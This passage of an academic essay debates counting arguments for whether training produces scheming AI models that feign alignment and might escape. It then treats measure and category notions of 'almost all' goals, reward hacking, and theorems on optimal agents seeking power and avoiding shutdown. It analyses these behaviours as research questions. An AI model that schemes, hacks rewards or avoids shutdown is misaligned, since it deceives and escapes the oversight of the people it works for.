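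Carlsmith describes a "strict counting argument" for expecting schemers, though he doesn't fully endorse it. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. A high-scoring model that isn't a schemer must want something fairly specific, either the coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always accompanies the coins. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because any of these could give it a reason to collect coins for now. In this sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers, so, other things equal, SGD should select one.

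One of his caveats is that the goal space seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure rather than a count. He notes that parameter settings on a real computer can literally be counted, because they are finite. Another caveat is that scheming has to be a good strategy for all those goals, and it may not be, since training could keep changing the model's goals while it schemes.

Carlsmith mainly doubts the inference from how many goals of a given kind exist to how likely training is to select that kind. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but people still build cars. If Bob's neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Likewise, SGD may favor one class of models as a whole. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that one step of gradient descent can halve the set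 of remaining goals. A hundred such steps would then cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

A training step changes the ratio in that calculation only if it removes schemers faster than other models. If training treats both classes alike, the ratio is still $2^{100}$ after a million steps. Carlsmith sees a possible difference between them, because a schemer uses computation to plan its deception that another model can use for the task.

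He also describes a hypothesis from Chris Mingard and collaborators that SGD behaves roughly as if it drew networks at random from the distribution used to set the initial parameters until one performed as well as the trained network does. If this held for models capable of scheming, that distribution would be the measure the counting argument needs, and the probability of a schemer would be the schemers' share of high-scoring networks under it. Nobody knows how to calculate this share. Carlsmith guesses that the path SGD takes through the space of models matters, in which case the share would not settle the question anyway.

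Carlsmith is moved by a version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" to end up as a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them all. He calls this argument unprincipled, and wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously.

### The overfitting parody

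Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that overfits gets the training examples right but fails on new ones, and it can fail in almost any way. By this reasoning, SGD should produce networks that overfit, because there are "more" ways to overfit.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. Among all functions that fit the training problems, the share that also get at least half of the others right is below $10^{-184{,}000{,}000}$, yet trained networks do generalize. Limits on what networks can represent don't explain this, because networks can also represent functions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues,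 who deliberately trained networks to near-perfect accuracy on the training data and chance-level accuracy on new data. Many of these bad networks were close to the good one that ordinary training found.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for the faces of a die because manufacturers make dice so that each face is equally likely to come up. But it wrongly predicts that dice will often come to rest on a corner if it is applied to their orientation in space. The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the rule to variables that are explanatorily basic, but Belrose and Pope deny that goals are basic. They think a network learns many habits that particular contexts trigger, and that a "goal" is how people describe the resulting pattern. They put the probability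 that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the parody should count programs instead of functions. Many programs can compute the same function, and simple functions have more programs because the unused bits can take any value. For illustration, suppose that every program is exactly 20,000 bits long and that code for addition takes 1,000 bits. Then $2^{19{,}000}$ programs add correctly. Storing 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits, and code to look them up might take another 1,000, which leaves only about $2^{4{,}800}$ programs that memorize. Counting programs therefore predicts generalization rather than the overfitting predicted by counting functions.

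So the parody refutes a uniform distribution over functions but not other measures, which may or may not favor schemers. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, since a program that leaves its goal unspecified is both shorter and compatible with more goals. If a schemer needs $b$ extra bits of planning code, but the $g$ bits that would specify the intended goal can take any value, then schemers outnumber non-schemers by a factor of $2^{g-b}$.

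Byrnes would say $b$ is small, because a powerful AI can already plan and deceive. But Carlsmith gives a reason to think $g$ is small too. Any capable model must already represent what its trainers want, so making that its goal may take little more than pointing to it. Belrose and Pope would reject the whole calculation, because they don't expect networks to have a separate slot for a goal.

Another commenter cites an experiment with a game-playing agent. The coin always lay at the right edge of the level in training, and the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin. Countless other goals also fitted the new training data, but the agent learned none of them. Byrnes replies that this agent was far too simple to scheme, so training could still distinguish its possible goals by their effects, whereas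 a schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal.

Carlsmith's reply returned to the example of Bob, who goes golfing in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrong about his leisure. But if all we know about his dinner is that the city has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, it would still be odd to feel sure that he avoided Chinese food. Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference when one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and there are no clues. He added that any evidence that SGD disfavors schemers would matter much more than the merits of counting.

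Refuting an argument for a high probability does not establish a low one. Supporting the 0.1% estimate requires evidence about training, and Belrose and Pope offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply when subtle cues show that it could escape. This is the right kind of argument by the sceptics' standard, but it is short for such a small number. Hubinger cited experiments in which researchers deliberately trained language models to deceive, and safety training then failed to remove the deception from the large ones. Those experiments tested whether deception persists, so they don't show how often it arises.

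### Indifference over bit strings

Hubinger's formal model starts from fair coin tosses, which supply an endless string of bits for a computer to run as a program. Under these tosses, every infinite string has the same probability, zero. One of the essay's authors objected that no probability measure can give every infinite string equal probability, which is wrong as stated. There is no uniform distribution over the finite programs, however, because they are countably infinite. If each had probability zero, the total would be zero, and if each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite.

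The coin tosses avoid this problem by giving shorter programs higher probability. If the computer stops reading when a program is complete, a particular 10-bit program has probability $2^{-10}$ and a particular 20-bit program has probability $2^{-20}$, which is 1,024 times smaller. Hubinger is right that this weighting follows from indifference about each bit, but it also depends on the computer, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Giving every infinite string the same probability doesn't require a fair coin, because a coin that lands heads a third of the time also gives each of them probability zero.

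The remaining objection is that neural networks are not trained by tossing coins to write a program. The model therefore needs a further argument that SGD has similar biases. Hubinger said he had used the formalism to expose a mistake in the parody, and that he would gladly count network parameters instead if researchers understood them well enough.

### Arguments about the process

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is $\tfrac13$ if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, $\tfrac12$ if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and $\tfrac14$ if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" therefore has no definite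 meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord. The essay applies the same objection to claims about random goals, whether they come from confident optimists or confident pessimists.

One commenter objected that friendly goals occupy a tiny part of almost any sample space, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author pointed out that of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but natural selection produces legs easily. The author still allowed that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the more the count differs from how developers train these systems.

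Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments to the creationist calculation that a random string of amino acids would almost never make a working protein. That calculation is irrelevant because evolution selects for proteins that work. The comparison is fair to someone who counts all possible goals, but less fair to Carlsmith, who counts only models that already score well. Selection for high scores explains why the trained model scores well, but not why training produces one high-scoring model rather than another.

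### Explaining without a probability

Some philosophers argue that claims about almost all cases can explain things without using probability. A property is commonly called *typical* in a set if the members that have it make up nearly all of the set's measure. The measure here represents relative size, not chance. Wilhelm (2019), in *Typical*, argues that typicality differs from probability and that it explains, for instance, why gases expand. Tumulka, in *Typicality in Quantum Statistical Mechanics*, holds that typical behavior "needs no further principles for its explanation".

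The idea is persuasive for gases. If a box holds 10,000 molecules, each in the left or right half, then between 48% and 52% of them are on the left in more than 99.99% of the possible arrangements. A process would have to favor the uneven arrangements by a factor of thousands to make them common, and that factor grows enormously with the number of molecules. An explanation can therefore be good even if the probabilities it assumes are quite wrong.

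The cleaning robot's case is weaker. With a kitchen, an office and a dock, it avoids the dock for two thirds of goals, which is a majority but hardly typical. If there were a million rooms besides the dock, and we measured the goal space by drawing all the rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, avoiding the dock would be typical, since the exceptions would make up about a millionth of the space. But a designer who wants the robot to park itself at night will give the dock the highest reward, however small the set of exceptions is.

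Typicality alone can't explain the robot's behavior any more than it can predict it. If another designer deliberately gave the dock the lowest reward, the robot stays away because of that decision. Almost all goals would still have kept it away, but that isn't why it stays away. We can't know whether typicality explains the robot's behavior without knowing whether anyone selected for that behavior.

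Physicists face a similar demand. In *Demystifying typicality*, Frigg and Werndl (2012) try to connect typicality with a gas's dynamics, in response to the criticism that typicality explains nothing about the gas without that connection. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) examines what justifies the choice of measure and proves that, for certain systems, the dynamics leave little choice. A comparable defense of a measure on goals would have to start from training or design.

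In *The Typical Principle*, Wilhelm (2025) argues that one should believe whatever is typically true given one's evidence, and that in many cases this gives the same verdicts as the Principal Principle, the rule that degrees of belief should match known chances. For reward curves, the result depends on what "typically" means. If it meant "on a comeager set" or "on a prevalent set", someone who didn't know the selection process would have to believe, for each candidate distribution, that the goal lies outside that distribution's set $C$. For the actual distribution, this belief is false with probability 1.

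A typicality measure avoids that problem, but then the belief depends on the measure. If the measure is Brownian motion with volatility 1 but the selection process produces Brownian curves with volatility 2, the belief that the goal has quadratic variation 1 is almost surely false.

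## Where the notions agree: finitely many outcomes

A goal over finitely many outcomes is a finite list of numbers. For such goals, prevalence means the same as "almost every" in the sense of volume, so only volume and category can differ. For example, the set of goals that assign a Liouville number to a given outcome has volume zero but is generic in the category sense. The two notions agree, however, on nearly all the exceptional sets that arise in finite decision problems.

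### Countable unions of closed sets

Suppose a null set in $n$-dimensional space is a countable union of closed sets. Each of these closed sets is also null, so it contains no ball and is nowhere dense. Their union is therefore meager, and so is every subset of it.

This lemma applies to many claims because the set where $f = g$ is closed whenever $f$ and $g$ are continuous. So if a claim fails only where one of countably many such equations holds, and each equation holds on a null set, the exceptions are also meager. The lemma does not apply to the Liouville numbers because no countable collection of closed null sets covers them.

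A meager set can have positive measure, as fat Cantor sets do. To infer that a set is null from a proof that it is meager, we therefore need further assumptions about the set.

### Polynomials and tame sets

Polynomial equations satisfy such an assumption. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. A nonzero polynomial in $x$ and $y$ is a polynomial in $y$ whose coefficients depend on $x$. For all but finitely many values of $x$, some coefficient is nonzero, so only finitely many $y$ are roots. The solutions therefore have area zero. The same argument works for each additional variable. Thus a polynomial equation either holds everywhere or holds only on a closed null set, which is nowhere dense.

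*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) uses the corresponding fact for analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point. On a connected open region, the zeros of an analytic function are null and nowhere dense unless the function is zero throughout. Infinite differentiability isn't enough, because every closed set, including a fat Cantor set, is the zero set of some infinitely differentiable function.

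This extends to sets defined with inequalities. A set is *semialgebraic* if it is a finite union of pieces, each the solution set of finitely many polynomial equations and strict inequalities. A piece with no equations other than trivial ones such as $0 = 0$ is open. Any other piece lies inside the zero set of a nonzero polynomial. So a semialgebraic set either contains a ball or is both null and nowhere dense.

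*Continuity of set-valued maps revisited in the light of tame geometry* (2009) describes a wider class with the same property. An *o-minimal structure* is a family of sets that contains all polynomial zero sets and is closed under finite unions, complements and projections. Its members on the real line are all finite unions of intervals and points, which rules out the rationals, the Liouville numbers and every Cantor set. A set is *tame* if its intersection with every ball belongs to some o-minimal structure.

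If the goals with some property form a tame dense set, the exceptions form a tame set that contains no ball, so they are negligible both topologically and in measure. Without tameness, a dense set can itself be negligible in both senses, as the rationals are in the real line.

### Sard's theorem

Some exceptional sets consist of values of a function. A *critical point* of a smooth function from $n$-dimensional to $m$-dimensional space is a point where its derivative does not map onto the whole target space. When $m = 1$, every partial derivative is zero at such a point. A *critical value* is the function's value at a critical point. For example, $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$ has critical points $1$ and $-1$, with critical values $-2$ and $2$.

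Sard's theorem states that the critical values of a function from $\mathbb{R}^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^m$ form a null set if the function has $k$ continuous derivatives, where $k \ge 1$ and $k > n - m$. For a real-valued function on the interval $[0,1]$, the proof is short. We divide the interval into $N$ equal pieces. On every piece that contains a critical point, the slope has absolute value at most $\varepsilon_N$, where $\varepsilon_N$ tends to zero as $N$ grows because the slope is continuous. The function maps each such piece to an interval of length at most $\varepsilon_N/N$. There are at most $N$ of these intervals, so the critical values have total length at most $\varepsilon_N$.

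The lemma shows that the set of critical values is also meager. The critical points within distance $r$ of the origin form a compact set, so their image under a continuous function is compact and therefore closed. Taking $r = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ shows that the set of critical values is a countable union of closed null sets. The economist Gérard Debreu used Sard's theorem to show that almost all economies are well behaved.

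The condition on derivatives matters. In 1935 Hassler Whitney constructed a function on the plane with one continuous derivative that is not constant along an arc of critical points. Its critical values fill an interval, so they are not negligible in either sense.

*Continuity of set-valued maps revisited in the light of tame geometry* shows, without assuming differentiability, that the values at local minima form a meager set for a large class of functions that includes all continuous ones. In $n$-dimensional space, the set of these values is countable, and hence null, because each is the lowest value of the function on some ball with rational center and radius, and there are only countably many such balls.

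### Ties in a finite decision process

In a finite Markov decision process, write $f_\pi(s)$ for the expected discounted time that a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The policy's value is

$$V_\pi = \sum_s f_\pi(s)\, r(s),$$

which is linear in the rewards. Two policies tie exactly when

$$\sum_s \big(f_\pi(s) - f_{\pi'}(s)\big)\, r(s) = 0.$$

If the two policies have different visit distributions, this equation describes a hyperplane, the $n$-dimensional counterpart of a plane in three dimensions. There are finitely many policies that don't randomize, so finitely many hyperplanes contain every reward function for which two of them with different visit distributions tie. Every reward function outside these hyperplanes has exactly one optimal visit distribution.

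Turner and colleagues prove that a hyperplane has volume zero by noting that it is convex and contains no ball. This step from topology to measure is valid because a convex set that doesn't lie in a single hyperplane contains a small solid simplex, and therefore a ball. A fat Cantor set isn't convex, so it is not a counterexample.

Take a cleaning robot with three states. It starts in the hall, from which it can enter the kitchen or the dock. It can never leave the dock, but at each step in the kitchen it can stay or go back to the hall. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, it has three plans:

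| Plan | Time in hall | Time in kitchen | Time in dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the kitchen and stay | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ |
| Go back and forth | $\tfrac43$ | $\tfrac23$ | $0$ |
| Enter the dock | $1$ | $0$ | $1$ |

Going back and forth puts the robot in the hall at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a total of $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$. If the rewards are $h$, $k$ and $d$, the plans are worth

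$$h + k, \qquad \tfrac43 h + \tfrac23 k, \qquad h + d.$$

The plans tie in pairs on the planes $h = k$, $k = d$ and $h + 2k = 3d$, which meet in the line where all three rewards are equal. Off these planes, one plan is strictly best. For example, staying in the kitchen is best for the rewards $(h, k, d) = (0, 1, 0.5)$, going back and forth is best for $(1, 0, 0)$, and entering the dock is best for $(0, 0, 1)$.

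The discount rate can also vary. Turner and colleagues show that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, so ties still satisfy polynomial equations. For example, going back and forth ties with staying at the dock when $\gamma h + k = (1+\gamma)d$.

Any property that depends only on how finitely many policies compare in value defines a semialgebraic set of reward functions. For such a property, the exceptions have measure zero exactly when they are nowhere dense. So the claim that a given behavior is optimal for almost all reward functions in a finite process holds under both the category and measure definitions of "almost all", or under neither.

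### Why the optimal policy need not be unique

A policy specifies an action in every state, including states the agent never reaches. If the dock is best, the robot never enters the kitchen, so two policies that differ only in the kitchen have the same value from the hall. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues) gives a two-state example in which no reward function can separate two such policies. The tie disappears if an optimal policy must be optimal from every state. In the kitchen, staying is worth $2k$, while returning to the hall and then entering the dock is worth $k + \tfrac12 h + \tfrac12 d$. The two values are equal only on the plane $2k = h + d$.

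Duplicate actions are another source of ties. If two doors lead from the hall to the kitchen, they tie under every reward function that depends only on the state. A small bonus for using one door breaks the tie, but only if rewards can depend on actions.

A designer may want several policies to tie for optimal. Abel and colleagues ask when a reward function can make every policy in a chosen set optimal and all other policies worse. If the chosen policies have different visit distributions, any such reward function lies in the exceptional set, and there may be none. Suppose an agent reaches both of two states and has the same two actions in each. If the two policies that take different actions in the two states are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states. The two policies that repeat the same action are then optimal too, so no reward function can make only the first two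 optimal.

They also consider a weaker requirement, that every chosen policy be better than every policy not chosen. This requirement involves only strict inequalities, so if one reward function satisfies it, so do all sufficiently close ones. In their example, no reward function makes exactly three of the four policies optimal, but giving the second action a lower reward in both states makes all three better than the fourth.

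### Inferring rewards and hacking them

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behavior. If an optimal robot enters the dock, we learn only that $d \ge k$ and $3d \ge h + 2k$. These conditions leave a region of positive volume, so under neither notion does the behavior identify the rewards up to negligible exceptions. If the robot enters the dock on some days and stays in the kitchen on others, and both choices are optimal, then $k = d$. An observer who assumes that ties don't occur has to treat one of the choices as a mistake.

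In reward hacking, a pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose the agent may randomize, so that its possible visit distributions fill a region of at least two dimensions. From a point inside the region it can move a little in any direction. Some direction raises one value and lowers the other unless the two reward functions have the same direction within the region, and so rank all policies the same way, or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds for every pair of reward functions. The exceptional pairs satisfy polynomial equations, so almost all pairs are hackable in both senses.

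This changes if the robot can't randomize. The rewards $(0, 1, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1, 0.5)$ both rank staying in the kitchen first, going back and forth second and the dock third. Small changes to either reward function preserve this ranking, so the set of pairs that aren't hackable now contains a ball. If the robot can randomize, it can enter the kitchen with probability $\tfrac14$ and stay there, and otherwise enter the dock. This policy is worth 0.7 under the first reward function and 0.625 under the second, while going back and forth is worth about 0.667 under both. Switching between the two policies raises one reward and lowers the other, so the pair is hackable. Whether hackable pairs are "almost all" depends on which policies the agent can use, and category and volume give the same answer in each case.

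### Rewards of 0 and 1

Designers often use simple rewards, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else. With $n$ states there are only $2^n$ such reward functions. This finite set is null and nowhere dense, so a theorem about almost every reward function can fail for all of them.

The original robot chooses between a kitchen, an office and a dock. Almost every reward function ranks the three rooms without ties. But if every reward is 0 or 1, at least two rooms have the same reward, so every such reward function is an exception. There is a single best room only when exactly one room has reward 1, which is true for 3 of these 8 reward functions. With ten rooms, it is true for 10 of 1,024, so about 99% have a tie for best.

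Turner and colleagues use several 0/1 reward functions as illustrations. One gives reward only in a part of the environment that an agent starting elsewhere cannot reach, so all of that agent's options are worth zero and tie.

Treating the 0/1 reward functions as a goal space of their own doesn't help. Each point in this finite space is an open set, so only the empty set is meager. If each reward function also has positive probability, only the empty set has probability zero. The two notions then agree again, but neither allows any exceptions, so a claim about most 0/1 reward functions has to be based on counting or weighting them.

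### Near-ties and near-violations

A null exceptional set can also cause problems when the actual case lies outside it, because much of the space may lie close to it. A well-studied example comes from causal inference. Opening a window lets cold air into a room, but it may also make a thermostat turn up the heating. If the two effects cancel exactly, the window and the temperature are uncorrelated even though one affects the other. A causal model is *faithful* if it contains no such accidental independence, and many methods that infer causes from data assume faithfulness.

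The usual defense of this assumption is that violations are negligible. Boeken and colleagues prove that in a large class of models with finitely many parameters, the unfaithful parameter values are both null and nowhere dense if at least one value is faithful. For models that can't be described with finitely many parameters, they use only the topological notion, because there is no standard counterpart of volume.

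With limited data, however, a method can't distinguish a tiny correlation from zero. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) therefore measured how much of the parameter space lies near a violation in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. They studied linear models with normally distributed noise and drew the strength of each causal link uniformly from $[-1, 1]$. A model counts as a near-violation at threshold $\lambda$ if some correlation, possibly after controlling for other variables, is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value even though the causal links do not force it to be zero.

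They simulated 10,000 random models for each setting. With ten variables, each linked to two others on average, the near-violations made up about 70% of models at $\lambda = 0.001$, about 90% at $\lambda = 0.01$, and nearly all at $\lambda = 0.1$. Exact violations have probability zero in all three cases.

The exact violations lie on surfaces, and the near-violations lie in thickened versions of those surfaces. With three ordered variables, each affecting all later ones, there are already six surfaces: three planes, two surfaces of degree 2 and one of degree 3. More variables and links add surfaces and raise their degrees, so the surfaces can curve more and fill more of the space.

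The simplest case is a tree, in which $p$ variables have $p - 1$ links and no loops. After controlling for the other variables, the correlation across a link is no larger than the link's strength. A link with strength between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ therefore produces a near-violation, and each link has such a strength with probability $\lambda$. The probability of a near-violation is at least

$$1 - (1 - \lambda)^{p-1}.$$

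At $\lambda = 0.01$, this is about 9% for ten variables and 63% for a hundred.

Uhler and colleagues also tried excluding weak links. This greatly reduced the near-violations in trees but barely reduced them in models with many loops, where strong effects along different paths can cancel. The shares also depend on the distribution. All the surfaces pass through the point where every link has strength zero, so a distribution concentrated near that point would produce more near-violations.

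Reward functions have near-ties in the same way. If $n$ rooms have independent rewards, uniform on $[0,1]$, the two highest rewards are within $\delta$ of each other with probability $1 - (1-\delta)^n$. For $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 3% with three rooms and 63% with a hundred. A robot that picks the second-best room in a near-tie loses at most 0.01 in reward per step. But predicting which room it enters may require knowing its rewards to within less than 0.01, even though almost every reward function has a single best room.

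## What power-seeking theorems mean by "most" reward functions

Almost every reward function in a finite decision process has a single optimal visit distribution, but this doesn't tell us whether the agent avoids shutdown. In the best-known theorems on that question, Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in many environments. They define "most" by counting rearrangements of each reward function, so they need neither a topology nor a probability distribution on the whole goal space.

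A new floor plan for the cleaning robot shows how the count works. The left door of the hall leads to the dock, where the robot switches off for good. The right door leads to a corridor, from which the robot can enter either the kitchen or the office, where it then stays. Suppose that the robot maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future, so that its brief time in the hall and the corridor makes no difference. It goes left if the dock has the highest reward of the three rooms, and right if the kitchen or the office does.

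### Options and power

Turner and colleagues represent an agent's options by the visit distributions available to it. A robot in the dock has only one, because it stays there under every policy. A robot in the corridor has two, one for the kitchen and one for the office.

The *power* of a state $s$ is roughly the average value that an optimal agent can obtain from it, over reward functions $R$ drawn from a distribution $D$:

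$$\text{Power}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of an optimal policy. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control its current state. The later rewards have total weight $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction in front turns their sum into a weighted average.

If all rewards are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, the dock has power $\tfrac12$, the expected reward of one room, and the corridor has power $\tfrac23$, the expected value of the larger of two rewards. But if $D$ gives probability 1 to the reward function that equals 1 in the dock and 0 elsewhere, the dock has power 1 and the corridor has power 0. Turner and colleagues compare each distribution with its rearrangements so that they can say the corridor offers more power without choosing one distribution.

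### Copies and orbits

One set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. For an agent that maximizes average reward, only the long-run behavior has to match. Swapping the dock with the kitchen turns "end in the dock" into "end in the kitchen", which is possible through the right door, so the options on the right contain a copy of the option on the left. The option on the left does not contain a copy of the options on the right, because a swap cannot turn two different outcomes into the same one.

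We can apply the same swap to reward functions. If the dock has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with the kitchen's gives the kitchen the highest reward, so a reward function that favors left becomes one that favors right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so among all rearrangements of any one reward function (its orbit), right is optimal at least as often as left.

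For example, there are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the three rooms. The dock gets 10 in two of them, so those two favor left and the other four favor right. If the hall and the corridor are included and all five rewards are different, there are 120 rearrangements, but the ratio is still two to one.

An inequality holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, it holds strictly for at least as many members as the reverse inequality does, so ties count for neither side. Turner and colleagues call this count a vote. A single reward function counts as a distribution that gives it probability 1. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, this definition puts the counting measure on each orbit, which gives every member equal weight.

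"Most" is therefore a claim about measure within each orbit, which is a small finite set. Uncountably many orbits partition the goal space. The theorem holds without any rule for weighing one orbit against another, because no orbit has a majority for left.

The main theorem extends this reasoning to any agent that maximizes average reward. If one collection of long-run behaviors contains a copy of another, and neither collection shares states with the remaining behaviors that could be best, most reward functions favor the larger collection. So for any single state where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions favor ending up somewhere else. In Pac-Man, dying to a ghost leaves the game in one final state, while surviving keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favor avoiding immediate death, although hardly any resemble the game's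 usual score.

### Where the count needs care

Results for agents that discount the future require a closer match between the options, including what happens on the way to a final state. Suppose $\gamma = \tfrac12$, and write $d$, $k$, $o$ and $c$ for the rewards of the dock, kitchen, office and corridor. Apart from the hall's reward, which both plans receive, going left is worth $d$ and going right is worth

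$$\tfrac12 c + \tfrac12\max(k,o).$$

Every plan on the right passes through the corridor first, so no swap turns the left plan into one of them. More reward assignments can now favor left than right. Of the 20 different ways to assign the rewards $-2, 0, 1, 1, 1$ to the five states, nine favor left, seven favor right and four produce a tie. If we add a second corridor between the hall and the dock, swapping the two corridors as well as the dock and the kitchen gives a copy again. At least as many assignments then favor right as left at any discount rate.

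An action can also be optimal for most reward functions without seeking power. Consider five rooms in a row with one-way doors between them. The robot can stay in any room or move on to the next, and it maximizes average reward. If rewards are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, the first room has power $\tfrac56$, the expected value of the largest of five rewards, and the second has power $\tfrac45$. Moving from the first room to the second therefore reduces the robot's power. But the best room is beyond the first with probability $\tfrac45$, so the robot usually moves on. Turner and colleagues give another environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

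### Open sets on both sides

None of the genericity notions can replace the count in the robot's choice between left and right. The robot goes left whenever the rewards $(d,k,o)$ are close to $(1,0,0)$, and right whenever they are close to $(0,1,0)$. As with the original floor plan, the set of reward functions for each choice contains a ball, so neither set is null, meager or shy.

We can use a probability measure to compare the doors, but the result depends on which measure we choose. Suppose the three rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and that the dock's reward has mean 10 while the other two have mean 0. This distribution has positive density everywhere, yet the robot goes right only if the kitchen or the office has a higher reward than the dock, which has probability below one in 500 billion.

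This doesn't contradict the theorem. If we permute only the three rooms, the orbit of this distribution has three members, one each with the mean of 10 assigned to the dock, the kitchen and the office. Left is nearly certain under one of them and right under the other two, so most of the orbit favors right. Someone who already knows that designers favor the dock learns nothing about the robot's choice from that result.

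The count does give a probability if permuting the rewards among states leaves the distribution unchanged. Swapping the dock's and the kitchen's rewards then maps the reward functions that favor left onto an equally probable set that favors right, so right is at least as likely to be favored as left. The condition holds for independent rewards with a common distribution and for many distributions with correlated rewards.

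### Random utility functions

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) builds this symmetry into the definition of a random goal. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximizes expected utility. Each branch gives it access to a set of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over the outcomes, and more power means access to a larger set.

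Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution with three properties. The distribution is *symmetric* if permuting the utilities of the outcomes does not change it. It is *regular* if every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability. It is *almost surely non-uniform* if the utility functions that value all outcomes equally have probability zero. ("Non-uniform" here means "not constant" and has nothing to do with uniform distributions.)

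Regularity requires a distribution to give positive probability to every set of positive volume, but it also allows a null set to have positive probability. For example, suppose we toss a fair coin. On heads, we draw all the utilities independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$. On tails, we choose one outcome at random, give it utility 1 and give the rest utility 0. This distribution has all three properties. But with three outcomes, at least two have equal utility with probability $\tfrac12$, although such utility functions form a null set. A theorem about almost every utility function could therefore fail half the time for Tarsney's random agents. He needs the third property because regularity alone would allow constant utility functions to have positive probability.

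Tarsney's Proposition 1 concerns *inclusion*. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger branch. To prove this, take a lottery $\ell$ that only the larger branch offers. The lotteries in the smaller branch form a closed convex set, because the agent can randomize between plans. A hyperplane therefore separates $\ell$ from that set, so some utility function gives $\ell$ a higher expected utility than anything in the smaller branch. Let $\delta$ be the difference in expected utility between $\ell$ and the best lottery in the smaller branch. If each outcome's utility changes by less than $\delta/2$, the agent still prefers $\ell$. The set of utility functions for which the agent strictly prefers the larger branch therefore has positive volume, and regularity gives it positive probability. Otherwise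 the branches tie, and Tarsney assumes that the agent then chooses at random.

The argument needs positive probability on open sets, but not symmetry. It also gives no lower bound on the advantage. If the agent strictly prefers the larger branch with probability $p$, it chooses that branch with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac p2$. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, and the distribution nearly always gives utility 1 to one random outcome and 0 to the rest. If one branch leads only to the kitchen and the larger branch lets the agent choose between the kitchen and the office, the agent strictly prefers the larger branch about 1% of the time. It therefore chooses that branch about 50.5% of the time.

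Proposition 2 gives a much stronger result under a stronger condition, *interiority*. If the larger set contains the smaller one in its interior, meaning that it extends beyond the smaller set in every direction, a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. This is because the agent can always start from its favorite lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger set.

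For example, suppose the first branch gives each of three outcomes probability $\tfrac13$. In the second, the agent picks one outcome to have probability $\tfrac12$, and the other two get $\tfrac14$ each. If the highest utility is $M$ and the average of the three is $m$, the first branch is worth $m$ and the second is worth $\tfrac14M + \tfrac34m$. The second is worth more unless all three utilities are equal.

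The only exceptions to Proposition 2 are the constant utility functions, which form a line segment in the cube of all utility functions. This segment is closed, null and nowhere dense, so the proposition holds for all but a negligible set in terms of both category and volume, unlike the claim that most reward functions favor the right door. Proposition 2 holds with probability 1 under any distribution with a density. For distributions without a density, this requires assuming explicitly that constant utility functions have probability zero.

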